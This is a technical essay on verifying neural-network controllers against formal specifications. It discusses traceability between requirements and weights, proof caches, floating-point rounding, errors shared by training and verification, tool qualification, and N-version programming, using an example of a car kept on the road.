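One solution is Murray's checker, which bounds how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires the network to pass by at least that margin. It takes milliseconds per input. Murray proved the method correct in Rocq, but the Python program that implements it is unverified. The method covers only robustness for fairly simple classifiers, so it cannot yet handle a requirement like the car's.

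Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, rather than the ONNX file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes writing the network out as C code, which fixes the order of operations, and then applying tools for checking ordinary software. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, those tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

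Quantised networks offer some hope because integer sums are the same in any order, provided they do not overflow. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that for linear specifications, verification remains in NP, the same complexity class as with exact numbers. Sound tools are therefore possible in principle, but not necessarily fast. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), which concerns small embedded devices, describes the existing remedies as far too inefficient for practical use.

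Szász and colleagues doubt that any verifier can be sound for every possible deployment with a reasonable amount of computation. They expect a practical verifier to need a device that always calculates in the same order, and full knowledge of that order and the rounding rules.

The `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes engineers state that they are assuming exact arithmetic, but the result still depends on that assumption. Roy and colleagues also suggest using the format's two-network queries to compare a network with its quantised version. Such a query could show how much rounding the weights changes the output, but a verifier that treats both networks as real-valued would still miss the rounding that happens while they run.

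Vehicle does not yet solve this, and Daggitt and colleagues list quantisation as an open problem. For now, an engineer can add a safety margin by hand, but someone must first establish how far the deployed car controller's output can differ from the real-number controller's. If the difference is never more than 0.05, verifying the requirement with a limit of 1.20 instead of 1.25 is enough for the proof about the car.

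## Which trace links a shared specification supplies between requirement and weights

Safety assessors expect traceability as well as a proof that the car stays on the road. For a neural network, the recorded links have to run from the requirement to a file of weights, and people can mean several different things by such a link.

### What assessors expect of ordinary software

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers break each system requirement into more detailed software requirements and write code for those. They record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. *What Is AI Traceability?*, a web page by Jama Software, which sells tools for this work, describes a similar arrangement for cars.

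An assessor can follow the links from requirements to code to find requirements that nobody implemented, or from code to requirements to find code that no requirement explains. Such code may do something nobody asked for. When a requirement changes, the links show which code and tests need rechecking.

Suppose an ordinary program steered the car, and one of its lines computed $x_1 - 2x_0$. An assessor could use a link from the requirement to that line to find out why the line exists, which tests cover it and where to look if the car behaves incorrectly.

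Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at aerospace companies, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a network's individual weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. They add that test coverage, a common safeguard in ordinary software, also stops working. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches may have no requirement behind it. But every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

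### What current texts ask of learned components

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly asked for links to the data and the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants should document the whole path from raw data through training runs to the deployed model. The delivered model should correspond to a known training setup and data set, so that engineers can look for the causes of a fault.

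EASA is turning this guidance into rules. Its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on the second issue of the concept paper. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that a three-month consultation on the first proposal began in November 2025. EASA describes that proposal as a set of detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, a second proposal planned for 2026 was to apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In a 2026 summary, EASA also lists configuration control (tracking and controlling which version of each item is in use) among the evidence it expects.

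The US Federal Aviation Administration works case by case. Under one of its principles, certification will require showing that an AI system's decisions can be traced to requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The manufacturer's submission covered the network's design, the data sets, the training procedure with its tools and parameter choices, and the test results.

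SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their committee explains that engineers can trace source code to requirements, but that the low-level design a machine learns is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The committee planned at the time to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

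ISO has already published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example with a network that detects road signs. One requirement is that the network detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins combines this with two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, then derives requirements on the data. For example, every road sign in the images must be one used on British roads. The images came from Germany, so signs not used in Britain had to be removed.

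ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to trace the data requirements to the safety requirements, and to trace those safety requirements to the ones that the wider system places on the network, or to the hazards and assumptions behind them. Hawkins also logs the choice of model and training method, with reasons. None of the provisions in the example requires a link to individual weights.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What engineers should trace or control |
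|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | Requirements, code and tests |
| EASA's AI specifications | First proposal published in November 2025 | Data, training runs and the deployed model |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, covering networks that do not go on learning in service and excluding the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels | Performance, data quality and the development process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | System requirements, the network's safety requirements and data requirements |

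These texts leave the choice of method fairly open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that regulators offer no guidelines on which tools to use for EASA's objectives. It says that part of a key remaining challenge is traceability between a system's operating conditions and the network itself.

### Three meanings of "traceable weights"

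For ordinary code, one link can cover a requirement's influence, its fulfilment and its place in the program. For a network, these come apart:

- *History*: the requirement influenced the training that produced these weights.
- *Satisfaction*: these exact weights meet the requirement.
- *Location*: these particular weights implement the requirement, as a line of code would.

The rules for data and training records mostly cover how the weights were produced, and verification checks whether the network satisfies the requirement. DO-178C's links between requirements and code come closest to identifying where a requirement is implemented.

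Satisfaction also works in only one direction, from requirement to weights. Marabou's proof shows that the car's controller keeps $f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1$ between −1.25 and 1.25, but does not cover what the controller does within that range. A controller that swung from one end of the range to the other whenever a reading changed slightly would pass. An assessor would find no requirement that explains the swinging. In ordinary software, backward links help to expose this kind of unexplained behaviour.

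### The argument from a single source

The case for a shared specification as a source of trace links runs as follows:

1. The engineer writes the requirement once.
2. The compiler preserves its meaning in both the loss and the queries.
3. The loss shaped the weights.
4. The verifier accepted those weights.
5. Therefore the weights trace to the requirement.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on whether "trace" means satisfaction, history or location. Satisfaction needs only the fourth premise and the part of the second about queries. History needs the third premise and the part of the second about the loss. The first premise, that engineers trained for and checked the same thing, connects satisfaction and history. The argument doesn't support location.

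The first premise is true of the formulas but not of everything else in the process. Training and verification still receive parameters such as `epsilon` separately, and someone has to derive the constants 3.25 and 1.25 in the specification from the requirement on the car.

A theorem prover can check that derivation. If an engineer narrows the road in the Agda model but doesn't change the specification, the proof fails, because the old limits let the car drift almost 3 metres from the centre line. The exported specification therefore gives a machine-checked link from the network's property to the requirement on the car. Without the theorem prover, the link is algebra that someone has to remember to update.

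Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss and the verifier queries are "logically equivalent in some general sense", and they conclude that engineers verify the same property that they train for. The proof supports the claim that the loss and the queries have the same meaning, but it does not show that a low loss predicts successful verification.

The third premise is easy to overstate, because a training script can include a loss that changes nothing. In the dice experiments, two of the fuzzy logics apparently gave the networks no gradient to learn from. An accurate log for these networks would still have listed the requirement, the logic and the loss, even though the requirement probably had no effect on the weights.

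A control run would give better evidence. The engineer trains twice from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, once with the logical loss and once with $\lambda = 0$. If the final weights are identical, the logical loss had no influence. If they differ, the engineer still has to check whether the logical loss helped, for instance by comparing how many cases the verifier proves for each network.

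### What the proof cache records

Vehicle keeps its evidence for the fourth premise in a *proof cache*, a file it writes after verification. The cache stores the tree of queries, the verifier's answer to each one, and the location and *hash* of every network and data set used in the verification. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash, so the hash identifies the exact file that Marabou examined. An older edition of Vehicle's manual also lists the specification's original text and the parameter values among the cache's contents.

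The command `vehicle validate` finds the files again, recalculates their hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, the old result stands and Marabou does not have to run again. If they differ, the command stops with an error. It also fails when somebody has only moved or renamed a file. According to the 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, both Agda and Rocq can use the cache.

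The cache is a good record that a network satisfies its requirement, but one weakness, according to the manual, is that Vehicle does not detect changes to the network while verification is running. Proving the car's requirement takes two queries. If a training script overwrote the network file between them, Marabou would rule out one kind of violation for the old controller and the other kind for the new one, leaving neither with a complete proof. Working on a read-only copy avoids this.

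The check's other weakness is that it covers the file at the recorded location, which may not be the file in the car. An engineer can compare the installed file's hash with the one in the cache, but this works only if the car runs the ONNX file itself. A converted or quantised version will have a different hash, so somebody has to show separately that it still meets the requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues list a similar objective in EASA's guidance.

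None of the published descriptions of the cache mentions the training history, such as the loss, the differentiable logic, $\lambda$ or the training run. The cache covers the data sets that the specification names, such as the images around which Marabou checks robustness, but these need not be the training data. The car's specification names no data set, so its cache would not identify the data the controller learned from.

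### Four cases

A network can pass verification without having been trained on the loss. The published controller for the car is an example, since its developers did not train it with Vehicle. The third premise is false in this case, but the proof that the car stays on the road is just as strong, because whether a network satisfies the specification does not depend on how it was trained.

A network can be trained with the loss and still fail verification. For example, Marabou could not verify a single case for the MNIST classifiers trained with Gödel logic. An engineer could produce a complete and accurate record leading from the requirement to these weights, but it would not be evidence that the weights met the requirement.

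If engineers retrain a network after verifying it, perhaps on a month of new driving data, the new file has a different hash, so the check correctly fails. The old result applies only to the old file. The engineers can reuse the queries and the theorem prover's argument, since neither depends on the weights, but they have to run Marabou again. The new weights have a history link only if the new training run included the loss, and the engineers cannot determine that from the cache.

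Retraining after approval is common enough that ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation and reapproval.

**A requirement that changes while the weights stay the same.** Suppose the car moves to a road five metres wide. The edge is now 2.5 metres from the centre line, so the largest possible reading is 2.75 metres. Subtracting 0.75 for the sensor and 1 for the wind leaves 0.75 for the controller:

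$$|x_0| \le 2.75 \;\wedge\; |x_1| \le 2.75 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 0.75$$

The engineer edits the specification and runs `vehicle validate` on the old cache. The network file has not changed, so the hashes match. The manual does not mention comparing the stored specification with the edited one, so the check would presumably pass. The old result is still true, but it applies to the six-metre road in the original specification. The cache keeps that specification, so a short script could detect the change by comparing the two texts.

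An old proof can still be useful after the requirement's text changes. If the engineer keeps the six-metre road but learns that the wind never shifts by more than 0.8 per step, the limit on the controller rises from 1.25 to 1.45 and the range of readings stays the same, so any controller that met the old requirement meets the new one. Comparing hashes can't establish that the old requirement implies the new one, because it shows only that the texts differ.

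| Case | History link | Satisfaction link | What the cache shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, trained without the loss | None | Intact | A valid result |
| Trained with the loss, fails verification | Intact, if the loss changed the weights | None | A failed result |
| Retrained after verification | Only if the new run used the loss | Broken until somebody verifies the new file | An error, because the hash has changed |
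| Requirement changed, same weights | To the old requirement only | To the old requirement, and to the new one only if the old one implies it | A valid result for the old text |

### What a record of training would need

An engineer could supply the missing history with a second record, made during training. To cover the choices that affect the weights, it would have to contain at least:

- the text of the specification, its parameter values and the version of the compiler
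- the differentiable logic, and $\lambda$ or the rule that adjusts it
- the settings of the search for bad inputs
- hashes of the training data and the starting weights
- the random seed and the versions of the software libraries
- the hash of the finished network file

If the last item in the training record is the same hash that the proof cache begins with, an assessor can follow a path from the specification through training to the verified file. If the engineer converts the network to ONNX between training and verification, the record needs an entry for that step too. Much of this is standard practice, known as "model lineage", which Jama Software describes as covering the code, data, settings and training framework. The unusual part is that the training record and the cache would share a specification.

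Such a record would still be weaker evidence than the cache. Anyone with the network file can rerun Marabou to see whether the property holds, without trusting the people who trained the network. But an assessor who is given a claim about how the network was trained has to trust the log or repeat the training. Repeating it may not reproduce the same file, since small rounding differences can build up over thousands of steps.

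### What the training link adds

Once a verifier has proved that a network meets the specification for every input, knowing how the network was trained does not make the proof more valid. The best argument for the training link is that it helps engineers keep up with changes and explains why verification could succeed at all.

In the narrower-road example, an engineer with separate tools has to find 3.25 and 1.25 in the training code, work out the rescaled versions in the query, and change both. If the training code keeps the old numbers, the verifier will probably reject the next network, and the engineer may spend days looking for the reason. With a shared specification, the engineer changes the numbers once. If the engineer then retrains the network, the training loss uses the same limits that Marabou will check.

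The explanation matters because networks trained on data alone rarely pass verification, while a good logical loss can raise the share of proved cases several times over, as it did in the experiment with clothes and footwear. An assessor can reasonably ask how the developers produced a verified network and whether they could do it again after the next change. It is a better answer that they trained the network to meet the requirement than that they tried many networks until one passed.

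A network's training history can affect how much to trust the verifier's acceptance of it, since verifiers have bugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier accepts every network that meets the specification and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 that don't. If only 1% of networks trained on data alone meet the specification, then out of 100,000 such networks the verifier accepts 1,000 correctly and 99 by mistake, so about one acceptance in eleven is wrong. If training with the loss raises the share to 80%, it accepts 80,000 correctly and 20 by mistake, so about one acceptance in 4,000 is wrong. This assumes that the specification is right and that the verifier wrongly accepts failing networks equally often after either kind of training, which may not be true if training with the loss produces many near misses.

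This kind of process evidence is close to what EASA calls *learning assurance*. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote covers planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Training with a logical loss derived from a reviewed specification could plausibly be such an action, although no regulator has said whether it would count.

### Why no weight has an address

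Neither the loss nor the verifier identifies which weights implement a requirement, partly because many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and a layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged, because $\max(0, 2a) = 2\max(0, a)$. All these networks meet the same requirements, so meeting one cannot depend on a particular number being in a particular place.

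Some unit in a given network may still do a job that people can identify. ISO's draft has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, which suggests a coarser kind of location. But the specification would help little in finding such units, because it treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that when a proof depends on meaningful parts inside a network, engineers can probably split the network into separate components, each with its own specification.

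The car's controller is simple enough to show what location would look like. The ideal correction $x_1 - 2x_0$, written for rescaled inputs, is

$$y = 4 - 16z_0 + 8z_1$$

This network has two weights and a constant. Substituting its output for $y$ in the query's expression $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y$ gives exactly 4 for every input, the middle of the permitted range from 2.75 to 5.25. The weight −16 cancels the current reading, and 8 cancels the previous one. An engineer can also change one weight and check whether the requirement still holds. With −15 in place of −16, the expression never exceeds 4.91, so it does. With −14 the expression reaches 5.81, so the car could leave the road.

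### Writing the weights from the specification

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) did the same with larger networks, using a language model. Given a plain-language description of a task and a fixed network layout, the model writes a short Python program that sets every weight without training data or gradient descent. The researchers then try to prove that the network gives the right answer for every input in a stated range.

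The study tested 15 networks of this kind on tasks such as checking a card number, finding the day of the week and detecting check in chess. Twelve were provably exact, one of them after a correction. The study also generated 30 new specifications with random details, so that the model, Claude Opus 5.5, could not have memorised the answers, and scored only its first attempt at each. Twenty-five of the resulting networks were exact. The other five calculated tax to within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. A much smaller open model met the study's pass mark, which allows a tax error of up to a dollar, on 23 of the 30 specifications, and on 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

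The proofs also deal with rounding, which undermines most guarantees about trained networks. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, exactly. The written networks mostly use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. If the absolute values of the terms a unit adds never total more than $2^{24}$ times the finest binary step in use, no partial sum needs rounding and the order of addition doesn't matter. Running the network on every input then proves how it behaves in the arithmetic it actually uses. When there are too many inputs to run, the researchers use the network's structure. The card-number checker has $10^{16}$ possible inputs, but reading the digits one by one leads to only 145 distinct internal states, which take a tenth of a second to check.

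This route supplies a trace link that training does not, a Python program in which a reader can see why each weight is set. The program links the specification to the weights much as source code links a requirement to machine instructions. In the day-of-the-week network, every date came out a day wrong because the model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, and changing that number fixed the error. If a trained network were always a day out, there would be no such number to look for.

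Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed single weights and used their proof methods to determine whether each altered network was still exact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong. The weight-change experiments show which weights the result depends on, and the program shows why.

However, this route has no single source for the requirement. The language model works from a plain-language description, while the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, so the session that ran the study wrote separate reference solutions for the 30 new tasks. Somebody has to judge whether the description and the reference match, which is the kind of informal comparison that Vehicle removes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that their method will certify a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, as readily as a right one.

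The method also needs a specification that determines the correct output for every input. Vehicle's specifications only set limits, and the network learns the rest from data, so an engineer can use them for a controller that must also be smooth, efficient or comfortable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler than a network when a complete rule exists. For the car, one line of code would do the same job as the three hand-written numbers, and an assessor could trace it with methods DO-178C already provides.

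## Errors that training and verification share when they share a specification

The main objection to *shared provenance*, the derivation of both the loss and the queries from one specification, is that a mistake in the specification affects both. Training pushes the network towards the wrong behaviour, and the verifier then confirms that the network has it. An assessor can follow a complete set of trace links from the network back to the specification even when the specification is wrong. If two people had written the training code and the query separately, their versions might have disagreed, and the verifier's counterexample would have prompted someone to investigate.

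### A sensor scaled two ways

The car's specification rescales readings from the range ±4 metres. Suppose the programmers of the car's own software expected a wider range and used ±5 metres:

$$z_{\text{spec}} = \frac{x+4}{8}, \qquad z_{\text{car}} = \frac{x+5}{10}$$

Two successive readings of 3.25 then reach the network as 0.825, which in the specification stands for a reading of 2.6. Marabou has proved that the output lies between −3.85 and −1.35 for readings of 2.6, but the car needs an output between −4.5 and −2.0 for readings of 3.25. An output of −1.5 therefore satisfies the verified property but is outside the range the car needs.

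That output happens to be harmless. A car on the road can produce two readings of 3.25 only if the sensor overstates its position by the full 0.25 metres both times, which leaves enough room for the next step. But the same fault can put the car off the road on its second step. Suppose the car starts on the centre line with no sideways velocity, no wind and an accurate reading of 0. The wind shifts by 1 and carries the car to 1 metre, where the sensor reads 0.75. The network receives the inputs that stand for 0.6 and 0, and the verified property allows any output between −2.45 and 0.05 for those inputs. If the output is 0.04 and the wind again shifts by 1, the car ends up 3.04 metres from the centre. The real requirement would have kept the output below −0.25.

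A second engineer who wrote the query from the car's software would have used ±5, and the condition on the output would have been

$$3.75 < f(z) + 20z_0 - 10z_1 < 6.25$$

Even the hand-written controller $4 - 16z_0 + 8z_1$, which is perfect under the ±4 scaling, fails this condition. At $z_0 = 0.825$ and $z_1 = 0.175$ the middle expression is 6.95, so Marabou could return a counterexample. But if the second engineer had asked the first for the sensor's range, both would have used ±4 and the verifier would have found no counterexample.

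Training data can sometimes expose the mistake in the same way. If the recorded examples passed through the car's own software, the prediction loss trains the network toward the ±5 scaling, while the logical loss trains it toward ±4. A network that fitted ideal data perfectly would then fail the original query.

### A condition that no readings meet

Suppose the engineer swaps two signs in `onRoad` and writes `3.25 <= x ! now <= -3.25`. No number is both at least 3.25 and at most -3.25, so `onRoad` is false for every pair of readings. An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so `safe` holds for every controller, including unsafe ones.

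Both queries now require $z_0 \ge 0.90625$ and $z_0 \le 0.09375$. Neither has a solution, and verification succeeds almost at once.

When a condition is unsatisfiable, training has no inputs to search. Flinkow and colleagues define the region for such a condition as the empty set, and the logical part of their objective is the largest loss in the region, which doesn't exist for an empty set. The natural convention is to count it as zero, in which case the network learns from the data alone. Real software may do something else when a lower limit exceeds an upper one, such as stopping with an error or moving every starting point to one of the limits. If the software continues without a warning, the engineer sees a logical loss of zero followed by a proof, the same results as in a successful run.

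Published specifications contain similar mistakes. The drone requirement that defines "moving fast" by an impossible velocity would give an empty region if the software also applied the listed range. The software probably did not apply it, because the controller trained on data alone scored 0% on random samples, and an empty region would have no samples to test. In their collision-avoidance example, Flinkow and colleagues correctly state that the intruder flies at no more than 60 feet per second, but list 60 among the *lower* limits of the box. They use the box only as an illustration, but training on it would prepare the network for fast intruders instead of slow ones, and an attack confined to the same box would not reveal the mistake.

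### Independence between people

Safety engineers have long worried about checks that repeat the developer's mistakes. DO-178C sorts aircraft software into levels from A, the most critical, to E, according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. At the higher levels, some verification objectives require *independence*, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, with separate arguments about independence for Levels A and B. The draft aviation standard for machine learning excludes the two most critical levels, so the first networks approved under it may not face the strictest form of this rule.

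The rule requires separate people but allows them to work from the same specification. Programmers and testers of ordinary aircraft software also start from the same requirements, so sharing a specification does not by itself break with accepted practice. DO-178C deals with the risk of a shared error by having engineers review the requirements. But Holloway and Graydon observe that the standard places "foundational reliance" on the system requirements, which come from outside the software process. If those are wrong, a team can follow the standard fully and still deliver software that does the wrong thing.

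A compiler reduces the number of people who have to think about the requirement's text. In an ordinary project, a programmer reads the requirement to write the code and a tester reads it again to write the tests, and either might notice that no number is both above 3.25 and below −3.25. Vehicle replaces both readings with automatic translation.

DO-178C gives engineers a way to catch the scaling mistake. The ±4 range doesn't come from the requirement that the car stay on the road, so it would probably count as a *derived requirement*, one that engineers add during development. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), engineers should record why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment. Somebody who knows the sensor would then see the range. The engineers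 could also keep the range in a data file that both the specification and the car load. DO-178C has separate objectives for such files, including a check that they are correct and complete.

### Tools that insert faults and tools that hide them

The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) covers DO-178C and its companion document on tools, DO-330, which the FAA accepts together as one way to show that aircraft software meets its regulations. If engineers rely on a tool for a required activity and nobody verifies its output, these documents require them to *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, a paper from the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, the tool must be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

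The amount of evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. TQL-1 is the most demanding of the five tool qualification levels.

| What a fault in the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Hide an error, when engineers also use the tool's result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
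| Hide an error, with no other work dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Vehicle seems to belong in more than one row. Its loss compiler helps set the weights, so a fault there could insert an error. Its query compiler cannot change the weights, but a fault there or in Marabou could hide an error. The second row would apply if engineers cited Marabou's proof to justify running fewer other tests.

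Marabou checks the final weights, which is a good reason not to qualify the training tools when the query has a separate origin, but a weaker one when the loss and the query come from the same compiler. Daggitt and colleagues use one algorithm to unfold the specification's functions for both training and verification. If a bug in that algorithm swapped the two entries of a tensor, the loss and the query would agree with each other but both refer to the wrong readings. An assessor could reasonably ask for the shared parts of the compiler to meet the requirements in the first row of the table.

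According to the FAA guide, engineers must also assess a tool's known problems and deal with any that could affect the aircraft's software. For Vehicle, those problems would include the brackets missing from the published Rocq code.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

People argue for separate versions in the hope that different authors will make different mistakes. Software engineers tested this hope in the 1980s, when some critical systems already used *N-version programming*. In this method, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This redundancy works well for hardware, where parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not immediately follow that redundancy works well for software,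 because software faults are design faults.

In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

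Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings. For example, several programmers remembered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that put three points on a straight line. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

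Knight and Leveson acknowledged the limits of their result. They tested one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that N-version programming fails. Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method, blamed the result on a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been reported. They added that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs.

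Voting still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, although independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.000001. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that the most critical systems need.

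The same figures are more encouraging for an engineer who wants a second version only to detect mistakes. When one of the 27 versions failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. One very unreliable version lowers this rate, but without it the rate is still at most 4%. Comparing two versions would therefore have exposed the great majority of failures.

All 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked from the same specification, so the experiment did not test separately written ones. Earlier use had already removed many ambiguities from the specification, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from it. A mistake in the specification would probably have reached all 27 programs.

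Two projects came closer to using independent specifications. C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues compared two independent specifications in a formal language mathematically, which let them repair specification faults before anyone wrote the programs. John Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all three, so the independence was "syntactic only". The traditional way of verifying a network has the same weakness if one engineer writes the training code, the query and the theorem prover's version. Comparing the three would reveal a number mistyped in one of them, but not a wrong belief about the sensor, because that would appear in all three.

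### Which check catches which fault

Defenders of a single specification can point to several other safeguards, each of which catches some faults and misses others.

| Check | Car rescales from ±5 | Condition that nothing meets | Compiler fault | Verifier fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain expert reads the specification | Only by comparing it with the car's code | Often | No | No |
| Proof about the whole car | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
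| Soundness proof for the compiler | No | No | Yes, in the parts it covers | No |
| Proof certificate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second verifier | No | No | No | Yes, unless it has the same fault |
| Search for readings that meet the condition | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Tests of the car's own software | Yes | If the network misbehaves | If the network misbehaves | If the network misbehaves |

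An expert reviewer who knows about roads would probably notice the swapped signs if both limits were on a single line, but might miss them if the limits were in different functions of a long file. The reviewer couldn't detect the error in rescaling from ±4 by reading that line alone, because the line is wrong only in relation to other software, which the reviewer may never see.

To use the verified property, the proof about the car must first show that a car on the road satisfies `onRoad`. With the signs swapped, this is impossible, so the proof fails. It also fails for any property too weak to keep the car on the road. The proof doesn't catch the scaling mistake, because the exported file contains the same `normalise` function as the specification, so the theorem describes a car that rescales from ±4.

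If two verifiers disagree about a VNN-LIB file, at least one may have a bug, or they may have interpreted the file differently. Roy and colleagues therefore stress recording which versions of VNN-LIB and ONNX a verification used, which people sometimes omit. Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Knight and Leveson found, independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed some of the effects of rounding.

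**Empty conditions.** An engineer can guard against these with one more property:

```
@property
notEmpty : Bool
notEmpty = exists x . onRoad x and steersBack x
```

One test is to have Marabou search for a pair of readings that meets the condition and that the controller handles correctly. If no such pair exists, either the condition is empty or the controller is wrong on every pair that meets it. A second useful test is to verify a controller that should fail. A controller that always returns 0 badly violates the car's requirement near the corners of the region, so if Marabou reports that it is safe, something is wrong with the specification or the tools. This test also catches some conditions that are far too narrow but not empty.

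Tests of the car's own software can find the scaling mistake with one reading if they check the numbers that enter the network. A reading of 3.25 should arrive as 0.90625 but arrives as 0.825. A reading of 0 would not reveal the mistake, because both formulas turn it into 0.5. Tests that check only the controller's output can miss the mistake for a long time. The hand-written controller that is perfect for ±4 goes outside the real limits only when $2x_0 - x_1$ exceeds 6.25 in size. The two readings are then more than 3 metres apart, which would hardly ever happen in ordinary driving.

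Differences in the software around a network are a realistic concern. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an image-recognition experiment in which accuracy differed by 6% once the researchers considered the whole pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

Testers can also share the mistake. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson mention a later study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that testers tend to overlook the same things as programmers. A tester who takes the ±4 from the specification will expect the wrong number, so a better test is to put the car a measured distance from the centre line and see what the network receives.

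### Whether one source is worth the risk

When people write the training code and the verifier query separately, a mistake in the training code alone mostly wastes time, because the verifier rejects the network. A mistake in the query alone is more dangerous, because the verifier may accept a property that is too weak, though the training code has still pushed the network towards the right behaviour. When both come from one specification, a mistake in it affects both training and verification, so neither makes up for the other.

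Using a single specification removes the mismatches that arise when people rescale and negate the same limits by hand, but it makes both training and verification depend on one short text. This works well if the engineers spend some of the time they save on checking that text, and badly if they take agreement between training and verification as a sign that the text is right.

They can also keep the single source and still get much of the benefit of separate versions. A second person writes another specification from the original engineering requirement, but nobody compiles it into a loss or a query. A solver then searches for network inputs and an output that satisfy one specification and violate the other. For the two scalings of the car, it could return $z_0 = z_1 = 0.825$ with an output of −1.5. The problem doesn't include the network, so it is small and quick to solve for linear requirements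 like the car's.

A second specification is cheaper to write than it used to be. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program. A language model could draft the second specification, but it should not work from a copy of the first. Whoever writes it also needs a separate source for facts such as the sensor's range, because two specifications that take ±4 from the same data sheet will agree whatever the car's software does.
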